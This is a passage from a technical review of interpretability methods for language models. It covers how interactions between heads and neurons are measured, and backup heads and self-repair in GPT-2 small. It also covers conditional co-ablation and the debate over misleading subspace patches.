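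These numbers don't distinguish a chain, in which A passes a signal to B, from a joint requirement, in which A and B work side by side and some later component needs both. Activation patching can distinguish them if it starts from a corrupted run in which nothing is ablated. In a chain, patching in the clean activation of either component is enough, because B recomputes its output from A's. Patching A, B or both has an effect of 4, so the interaction is 4 − (4 + 4) = −4. With a joint requirement, neither patch works alone, and the interaction is +4. "Restoring" a component can therefore mean either undoing its ablation or patching in its clean activation, and in a chain the two give interactions of opposite sign.

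The triple interaction doesn't distinguish three interchangeable copies from a three-step chain. It is +4 for both, whether the experimenter ablates the components or lifts the ablation, but their pair interactions differ.

### Synergy and redundancy depend on the convention

Researchers usually call interactions of one sign synergy and those of the other sign redundancy, but they disagree about which is which. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) ablate a set of heads, then restore some of them. They call it synergy when restoring two heads together helps more than the sum of restoring each alone. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) only ablates components, and calls it redundancy when the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. By these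 definitions, two interchangeable copies are redundant for Aghilar and colleagues but synergistic for Kendiukhov, and two components in a chain get the opposite labels.

Vig and colleagues patch activations from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt, rather than ablating or restoring them. They call components synergistic if their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Each patch both removes information about the nurse and supplies information about the man, so synergy could mean either that the new values work only in combination or that the old values were interchangeable copies, any of which was enough to keep the prediction at "she".

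Sign conventions can differ even within a paper. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) report margin changes as losses (positive means harm) but accuracy changes as gains (positive means improvement), and they warn readers about the difference. A reader comparing studies should check each one's starting state, intervention and outcome sign, and treat "synergy" and "redundancy" as shorthand for these.

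### Heads that add up and neurons that don't

Vig and colleagues compared joint and summed effects in five sizes of GPT-2. For attention heads, they changed the attention weights of every head at once on the sentences about a nurse and a farmer. The joint effect differed from the sum of the heads' separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias. The three most influential heads in GPT-2 small support the second conclusion, since one attends to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words after it, and the third to the other candidate.

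The first part is less certain, because the comparison covers all 144 heads together and interactions of opposite sign may cancel out. Changing ten well-chosen heads had as large an effect as changing all 144, because most of the others contributed little and many had effects in the opposite direction.

For neurons, Vig and colleagues used the prompts about professions and got a different result. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons combine synergistically.

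Much of this gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in the ratio of "he" to "she". If one neuron multiplies the ratio by $a$ and another by $b$, each regardless of the other, their interaction on this scale is

$$(ab - 1) - (a - 1) - (b - 1) = (a-1)(b-1),$$

which is positive whenever both push in the same direction. The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of neurons. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.04, their separate effects would sum to 4.0 and their joint effect would be about 49.5, although none of them would depend on any other.

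Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. The logarithm of the ratio equals the logit for "he" minus the logit for "she". Because the final residual stream is a sum, the effects of components that write to it independently add up in this logit difference, apart from the effect of the final rescaling.

The last column of the table gives the joint effects on this scale, recalculated from the published averages. Vig and colleagues do not report these converted values.

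| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

If each neuron's effect is small, the first column needs little adjustment, because a small effect is almost the same on both scales. For GPT-2 small, the comparison is then roughly 4.0 with 4.7 instead of 4.0 with 112.3. In the two largest models, the sum and the joint effect still differ by a factor of about two, and in the distilled model the sum is now larger than the joint effect.

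This is only a rough check, because the average of the logarithms can be lower than the logarithm of the average. If an intervention multiplied the ratio by 2 on one prompt and by 224.6 on another, the average would be 113.3, whose logarithm is 4.7, but the average logarithm would be 3.1. The real effects also vary widely. In GPT-2 small, the total effect, which equals the joint effect of all the neurons, averaged about 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. The average joint effect on the logit margin is therefore at most 4.7, and probably much lower.

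Neurons in successive layers also share paths. A late neuron's activation on the "man" prompt partly depends on earlier neurons, so adding up the effects of patching each neuron separately counts some of the same influence more than once, as in the toy chain. This pushes the sum above the joint effect and could hide positive interactions.

So the neuron result doesn't establish synergy independent of the choice of scale. Vig and colleagues repeated other analyses with three alternative measures and found similar patterns, but they did not report a comparison of joint and summed effects with those measures. Someone could settle this by recording the logit margin for each prompt and then averaging.

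The scale matters less for heads because the effects on the nurse-and-farmer sentences are small. GPT-2 small's total effect of 0.25 becomes 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. But in GPT-2 xl, 1.05 becomes 0.72, and heads' separate effects that sum exactly to their joint effect on one scale cannot do so on the other.

A positive interaction can still appear on the logit margin. Shreyas and colleagues edited neurons in medical language models by giving all the weights in a neuron's output vector the same size while keeping their signs. In MedGemma, editing the top-ranked neuron lowered the margin by 0.036, and editing the top eight together lowered it by 0.432. Eight effects of 0.036 would sum to 0.29, so the joint effect exceeds the sum unless some lower-ranked neurons have larger effects than the first. In AlphaMed-8B, the corresponding drops were 0.763 and 1.678, so the separate effects could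 simply add up to the joint effect.

### Why one score per pair is not enough

Even on a suitable scale, a single signed number for each pair can misrepresent how components work together. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for the exclusive-or (XOR) of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Knowing two of the bits gives no information about the output.

The effect of a set of bits is the change in the expected output when those bits take their actual values and the rest stay random. If any bit stays random, the expected output is ½, so every single bit and every pair has an effect of zero. Setting all three bits to their actual values changes the expected output to 0 or 1. The Möbius formula therefore gives zero for every pair interaction and ±½ for the triple interaction.

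Existing pair scores deal with this in one of two ways. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-SHAP give every pair a score of zero, so their pair scores don't show the cooperation. The Shapley interaction index averages each pair's interaction over the possible states of the other inputs. That interaction is 0 when the remaining bit is random and ±½ when it is known, so the score is ±¼. A reader can't tell whether such a score reflects a modest interaction between two bits or half of a larger one among three. The sign is also misleading. It is positive when the correct output is 1 and negative when it is 0, so the same computation looks like synergy on half the inputs and redundancy on the other half.

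Aghilar and colleagues replace the single score with three numbers for each component. Let $L(C)$ be the model's loss when only the components in $C$ work normally, and let $g_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\})$ be the gain from adding component $i$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= \min_C g_i(C) && \text{(unique)},\\
R_i &= g_i(\varnothing) - U_i && \text{(redundant)},\\
S_i &= \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\varnothing) && \text{(synergistic)}.
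\end{aligned}$$

The unique contribution is the least a component adds in any context. The redundant contribution is how much of its standalone gain other components can make unnecessary, and the synergistic contribution is how much more than its standalone gain it can add alongside other components. The three sum to its largest gain. In that order, each bit in the XOR example scores $(0, 0, ½)$ for squared error. In the toy case, with the margin in place of the loss, component A scores $(1, 0, 0)$ as an independent contributor, $(0, 4, 0)$ as a copy and $(0, 0, 4)$ in a chain.

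The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues note that it covers only this example and similar ones. The full set of Möbius terms also describes the XOR correctly, so the problem is stopping at pairs. Their own numbers lose information too, because each depends on the most extreme context and none distinguishes a chain from a joint requirement.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

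Aghilar and colleagues applied these ideas to ten heads from the indirect-object circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, duplicate-token head 3.0, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. They measured the logit margin with every subset of the ten working and the rest of the ten fixed at their average output. The model's other 134 heads always worked normally. They ran the experiment on five sets of 30 prompts, which took about 21 minutes on a single processor.

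For each pair, they found the largest positive and the largest negative interaction across the 256 possible states of the other eight heads. An interaction is positive when restoring both heads helps more than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. Each row of the table gives averages over the pairs in that row.

| Classes of the two heads | Pairs | Largest positive interaction | Largest negative interaction (size) |
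|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Some of these results fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Induction head 5.5 uses the record made by previous-token head 4.11, and the two interact positively, as heads that work in sequence should. Heads 5.5 and 3.0 signal the repeated name by separate routes, and they interact negatively, as partly redundant heads should. In one summary, Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs within a class as dominated by redundancy, but their averages show the opposite for both classes with more than one head.

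The name movers interact in both directions, depending on which other heads are working. A single score per pair would average this away.

A head's measured effect depends heavily on which other heads are working. When name mover 9.9 is the only one of the ten heads working, it changes the margin by −0.05, but in its best context it adds 0.53. Aghilar and colleagues present such heads as nearly undetectable by ordinary activation patching, but their single-head score comes from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, and a name mover can't do much without S-inhibition heads to steer it. Experimenters more often ablate one head in an otherwise intact model, which is a different context. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the baseline matters than that single-head tests miss name movers.

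Name mover 9.6 lowers the margin by 1.21 in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues link this to backup behaviour, although Wang and colleagues classify 9.6 as a main name mover. The drop could also occur because the head copies the wrong name when nothing steers it.

The scores also change with the set of heads analyzed. Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads, 23 of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. For the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads, the average positive interaction fell from 0.200 to 0.148, while the average negative interaction rose from 0.039 to 0.158. The standalone gain from head 8.6 fell from 0.47 to 0.02, presumably because the new baseline ablated more of the heads that head 8.6 relies on. Whether a head counts as "redundant" or "synergistic" therefore depends on which other heads are included, so anyone who tests a proposed cluster this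 way should vary the set of heads outside it.

### Joint ablations in a model of cells

Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in single cells, shows how easily a convention can lead to the wrong conclusion. He took eight triplets of sparse-autoencoder latents, most of them associated with the same biological process, such as cell division. For each triplet, he ablated every combination of its latents in 200 cells and measured the change in latents at a late layer.

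The joint effect of two latents averaged 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and the joint effect of three from the same process averaged 59%. Of 5,000 affected late-layer latents, 4,703 changed by less than the sum and seven by more. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and contains no logic gates that need several of these latents at once.

The toy case suggests the opposite on both points. Under ablation, interchangeable copies have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, because the damage appears only when all of them are gone. A gate that needs several inputs has a joint effect smaller than the sum, because losing any one input already does all the damage. A chain's joint effect is also smaller than the sum, and the earlier latents in each triplet may have acted through the later ones, since each triplet contained one latent from each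 of layers 0, 5 and 11. Partly overlapping signals could also explain the result, but the result is no reason to rule out gates.

The measure also makes joint effects look small, because Kendiukhov divides the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects, ignoring their signs. If one ablation raises a late latent by 1, another lowers it by 1, and the two effects add, the joint effect and the ratio are both 0, so independent latents would count as redundant.

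Pair interactions alone would make the ratio fall as latents are added, though he describes the fall from 74% to 59% as redundancy deepening with each added latent. If three latents each had an effect of 1 and every pair had a joint effect of 1.48, each pair interaction would be −0.52. Without a triple interaction, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 48% of the sum. The observed 59% is higher, so this rough calculation suggests a positive triple interaction, as in a three-step chain.

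### Dividing the remainder among the components

Researchers often want to state how much of an effect each component carries, so they have to put the interactions somewhere. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, describe one solution from epidemiology. With several mediators, the total effect is

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \sum_j \text{indirect}_j + \text{remainder}.$$

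The remainder contains the interactions and isn't attributed to any particular mediator, so the researcher doesn't need to know which mediators influence which.

Alternatively, a researcher can change the components one after another and credit each with the effect it adds, but the credit then depends on the order. If two components are interchangeable copies, the second one ablated gets credit for all 4 points of the lost margin, while in a chain the first one does. Averaging the credit over every possible order removes this dependence and gives the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides each interaction equally among the components involved.

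In the toy case, the Shapley values are 1 and 2 for independent contributors, and 2 and 2 for both the copies and the chain. They are the same whether the experimenter ablates or restores, which removes the problem with signs, but they also lose the information that distinguished copies from a chain. Shapley values can divide credit fairly among components that someone has already studied, but they are poorly suited to finding out how those components are organised.

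Rountree and colleagues use this average to evaluate networks that pass their decisions through human-labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft. In their network, concepts that applied to the situation accounted for 94.5% of the measured effect, compared with 50.0% in an earlier design. Such percentages can always be made to sum to 100, even when the contributions behind them are inseparable. Rountree and colleagues also train the network to make its concepts additive, by penalising the squared difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Ordinary language-model training has no such penalty, so there is no reason to expect the effects of heads or neurons to be additive.

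### Dependence without a common function

A non-zero interaction shows that, for a particular outcome, scale and starting state, components depend on each other, but they needn't share a function. In the 26-head analysis, Aghilar and colleagues found a strong negative interaction between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers, which counts as redundancy under their convention. Yet these heads are not substitutes for each other. Negative name mover 10.7 raises the margin by 1.05 when it is the only one of the 26 heads working, but lowers it by 2.02 in its worst context. This is plausibly because it suppresses whichever name it attends to, which helps when that name is "John" and hurts when other heads have directed its attention to "Mary".

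In Geneformer, the one triplet of latents that combined two biological processes, DNA repair and cell division, had a joint effect of 56% of the sum of the separate effects, close to the 59% for latents from a single process. This is only one triplet, and the two processes are related, but the result gives no sign that interaction depends on whether latents share a function.

Components can also share a function without interacting. If two heads both copied "Mary" to the output and each added 1 to the margin regardless of the other, their interaction would be zero.

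Interaction can also be misleading evidence of a cluster when the components are very general. In Wang and colleagues' ablations of GPT-2 small, the eleven MLPs after the first layer mattered far more together than one at a time, which is a large positive interaction. But removing all eleven could damage almost anything the model does, so the interaction doesn't show that they form a mechanism for choosing names.

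## Backup components that act only when others fail

Zeroing the outputs of GPT-2 small's eleven name-mover and backup heads together also lowers the model's logit margin more than zeroing them separately. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, on a template where the intact model's margin is 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
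| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone reduces the margin only slightly, but ablating both removes half of it. If each group counts as one unit, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, and interchangeable copies also have a positive interaction under ablation. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components respond to an ablation by making up for part of the loss. Ablating the name movers alone has a small effect because other heads compensate for them, and ablating the backups alone has a small effect because they have little to compensate for while the name movers work.

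### The Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022, they suspected that dropout had caused them. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it could favor networks with spare components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect* by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

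On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer (its direct contribution) and how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. In most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct contribution, although it should lower it by at least that much because later layers also lose an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

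In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, and the model did better without the head.

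Self-repair can occur without a backup component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of it, although the neurons differ between prompts.

In GPT-2 small, spares seem to account for only about half of the repair. Gong and colleagues report the direct contributions to the margin before and after they ablated the name movers:

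| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16. Much of the other heads' gain probably came from the negative name movers, because they had less to suppress.

### Preemption

Philosophers call this problem preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. A test that only checks whether the bottle would have broken without her throw therefore fails to identify the throw as a cause.

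Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption rather than overdetermination, in which Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at once and either would have broken it. He also says that simple ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup. That holds only when the backup compensates incompletely. If Billy never misses, removing Suzy's throw doesn't change the outcome, so ablation misses the first cause too.

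McGrath and colleagues suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causality could help decide which component is responsible. The theory allows a test to hold some facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed while Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. An experimenter can do the same in a network by ablating a component while holding its backups at their original outputs.

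### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method starts from a primary set $S$ that someone has already identified, here the three name movers. It looks for components that become more important once $S$ is gone. For each candidate $u$, it takes these steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate $u$ alone and record the change, $\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate $S$ alone and record the logits, $z_S$, as a new baseline.
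4. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together and record the change from that baseline, $\delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$.
5. Score the growth in the candidate's effect:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no change, and changes to likely tokens count most.

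If $S$ is a single component and we replace $\mathcal{E}$ with the loss of margin, the score equals the interaction under ablation from the toy case. It is +4 for interchangeable copies, −4 for a chain, and 0 for independent contributors, no matter how important those contributors are.

The difference $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$ is the sum of all the Möbius interactions that contain $u$ and at least one member of $S$. Two ablations per candidate therefore capture the sum of interactions of every order, but can't separate them. The score also ignores the direction of an effect, so a component that interferes more after $S$ is ablated can rank as highly as one that helps more.

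### Why tests on the intact network can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact network can't tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let $b$ be the backup and $n$ the irrelevant component, and let both have an activation of 1 in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when $S$ is present and 0 when it is not, and let $w$ be the contribution that $S$ makes to the logits. The model's output is

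$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$. The component $n$ doesn't appear.

While $S$ is present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and the derivative of the output with respect to $a_b$, $(1-q)w$, is zero. The same is true of $n$. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore be the same for $b$ and $n$.

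Once $S$ is removed, the output is $z_{\text{base}} + a_b w$. The backup $b$ now supplies all of $w$, so ablating it removes $w$, and its score is $\mathcal{E}(w)$, which is positive. Ablating the irrelevant component $n$ still does nothing, so its score is zero.

The proof covers only those three measurements. Weights, attention patterns or correlations between components might still distinguish $b$ from $n$. Real backups can also be partly active before anything fails, as they are in GPT-2 small.

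### Recovering the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of that effect | 0.665 |
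| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Growth in the gradient-based estimate | 0.938 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name, intact model | 0.96 |

The improvement comes mainly from comparing the two states, since the gradient-based estimate does nearly as well when used the same way. But the last two scores don't require removing anything, so these backups can be detected in the intact network. Part of those scores' success comes from depth, since all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the correlation score fell to 0.776 and the attention score to 0.788, while conditional co-ablation stayed at 0.909.

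A ranking can also have a high AUC despite many errors at the top. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, looking for heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. They found five, three of which were already known as backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at recovering these five heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

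The backups' growth depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal disturbs the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets recovered the backups at an AUC of only about 0.40. Removing a single name mover was enough to reach 0.94, while removing four unrelated heads along with the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

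### Stopping the backups from responding

If the backups carry out repair, preventing them from responding should undo some of it. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing the backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the drop from losing the name movers was 0.85 instead of 0.28. Ablating the backups instead of freezing them lowered the margin by 1.02 rather than 0.57, because ablation also removes what they contribute in the intact model.

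Freezing shows that a set of heads matters for repair, but not that it is the right set. The top eight heads gave a loss of 0.90 when ranked by conditional co-ablation, 1.97 when ranked by correlation, and 1.36 when ranked by the gradient-based estimate, whose top eight included no known backups.

Gong and colleagues also removed each selected set together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. The margin differed by 0.99 on average for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads, so conditional co-ablation came closer but still did not match the known backups well.

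Evidence from other mechanisms and models is weaker. The score correlated positively with repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four kinds of primary set, but the average correlation was only 0.123. Eight other models were tested on continuing a repeated sequence, with the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. With the primary set removed, also removing ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones in every model, by an average factor of 6.70. Choosing the heads with the gradient-based estimate, which uses only the intact model, gave an average factor of 6.86. These models have no documented backups, and removing heads that were already important would also do more damage than removing random ones, so this test doesn't show that conditioning on the primary set helps beyond GPT-2 small.

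### Repair by normalisation

Some apparent repair comes from the final normalization rather than from a response by any head or neuron. Before a transformer turns its final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head also amplifies the rest by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

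Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation, which Gong and colleagues use, can have an especially large effect on the size of the residual stream.

Gong and colleagues controlled for this by recording every normalisation layer's divisor in the intact run and reusing it in the ablated runs. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation therefore explains about a fifth of the backups' growth and makes them harder to pick out, but it doesn't create the result.

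### A switch or a proportional response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair releases an opposition that is already active in the intact model, rather than switching on "dormant" backups. A single ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests only one level of damage.

They used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, and moved the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the original activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the other prompt's activation. At each dose they measured how much a later head $r$ contributed to the margin. A switch would produce a flat line and then a jump. A proportional response produces

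$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

Of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11, seven fit such a line, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup 11.2 at −0.13. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, although Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of 10.6 tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they ablated all three name movers.

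Gong and colleagues' own data also look proportional. As they turned the name movers down by a quarter at a time, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't rule out other smooth curves, but an abrupt switch looks unlikely for these heads.

The same opposition appeared in four larger models that judged statements true or false. Some neurons in these models lowered the margin when the model was intact and raised it after the main signal was reversed. Normalisation can't explain this, because dividing a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign.

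### Whether a backup belongs to the mechanism

Whether to include the backups depends on what the mechanism is supposed to explain. They contribute only a little when GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John normally, so a simplified account can leave them out, just as one can explain how the bottle broke without mentioning Billy. But anyone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know what happens after components are ablated. With an account that left out the backups, they would greatly overestimate the effect of ablating the name movers. Wang and colleagues' completeness test applies this stricter standard to circuits.

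Whether a head looks like a backup also depends on the inputs tested. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names in more general text, even when nothing is ablated. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names on the original task too. This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. On this view, the first capable head copies the name, and later heads have less to add. "Main" and "backup" would then describe the order in which heads act rather than two kinds of head. Rushing and Nanda regard the hypothesis as speculative, and they note that other heads don't seem to compensate in this way for previous-token and induction heads.

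A component can help with repair without being part of the mechanism. Head 10.7 helps to restore the margin by suppressing "Mary" less, and normalisation helps by rescaling what remains, but neither takes over the copying. There is better evidence that the eight backups do the same job as the name movers. In the intact model, their attention from the final token to the correct name averages 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads, and they contribute more to that name's score when the name movers are removed.

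## Splitting a single component into directions and features

To look for parts inside a single head or layer, an experimenter changes its activation only along chosen directions. If $h$ is a component's activation on the current input and $h'$ is its activation on another input, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + P(h' - h).$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto a subspace, keeping the part inside the subspace and discarding the rest. The patched vector matches $h'$ inside the subspace and $h$ everywhere else. If the subspace is the whole space, this is ordinary patching. If it is a single direction with unit vector $v$, then $P = vv^\top$, and the formula changes only the coordinate of $h$ along $v$, setting it to that of $h'$.

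If different subspaces control different outcomes, the component is decomposable. Finding the subspaces is difficult, and so is knowing whether a successful patch acts on something the model uses.

### The same search in two places

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched GPT-2 small for the position signal, which the name movers use to avoid either the first or the second name. They used an optimiser to find the single direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They searched once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once in the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, and the name movers, which read it. Only the residual stream should contain the signal, since Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP.

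The table shows how much of the logit margin each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the optimiser | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
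| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The "disconnected part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so there Makelov and colleagues used the part of the direction that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries.

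In the residual stream, replacing one direction out of 768 has a slightly larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output, only slightly reduces this effect. In the MLP, replacing one direction removes almost half the margin, although replacing the whole layer removes none of it. Removing the disconnected part of this direction eliminates most of the effect.

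### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain the MLP result with a tiny network. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is always zero. The third passes $x$ to the output.

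Suppose that $x = 1$ and an experimenter patches from a run with $x' = 5$. Patching the third value gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching the first or second alone changes nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The unread value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant value. The output is exactly right, but the patch produces it through a route that the network never uses on its own.

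An MLP between two communicating components usually meets both conditions, because its neurons vary with the signal passing by and some combination of them can write to the direction that the later component reads. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is evidence against the idea that training put the signal there. They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that patching along such directions roughly corresponds to making a small edit to a layer's weights, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

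The MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel, in which case patching the whole layer would have no effect, but patching along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part.

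### The reply, and what to check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and some of that variation can lie along directions that later layers ignore. A genuine direction can therefore have a large disconnected part.

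Wu and colleagues' worked example is less convincing. They take the third hidden value of the tiny network, which carries the signal, and remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. This leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the vector is shorter than one unit, so the formula replaces only a fraction of the coordinate. Scaled to unit length, the vector moves the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but here it removes the loss. The misleading direction also recovers its full effect after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The tiny network therefore illustrates how a patch can mislead, but it doesn't show whether the test for misleading patches works.

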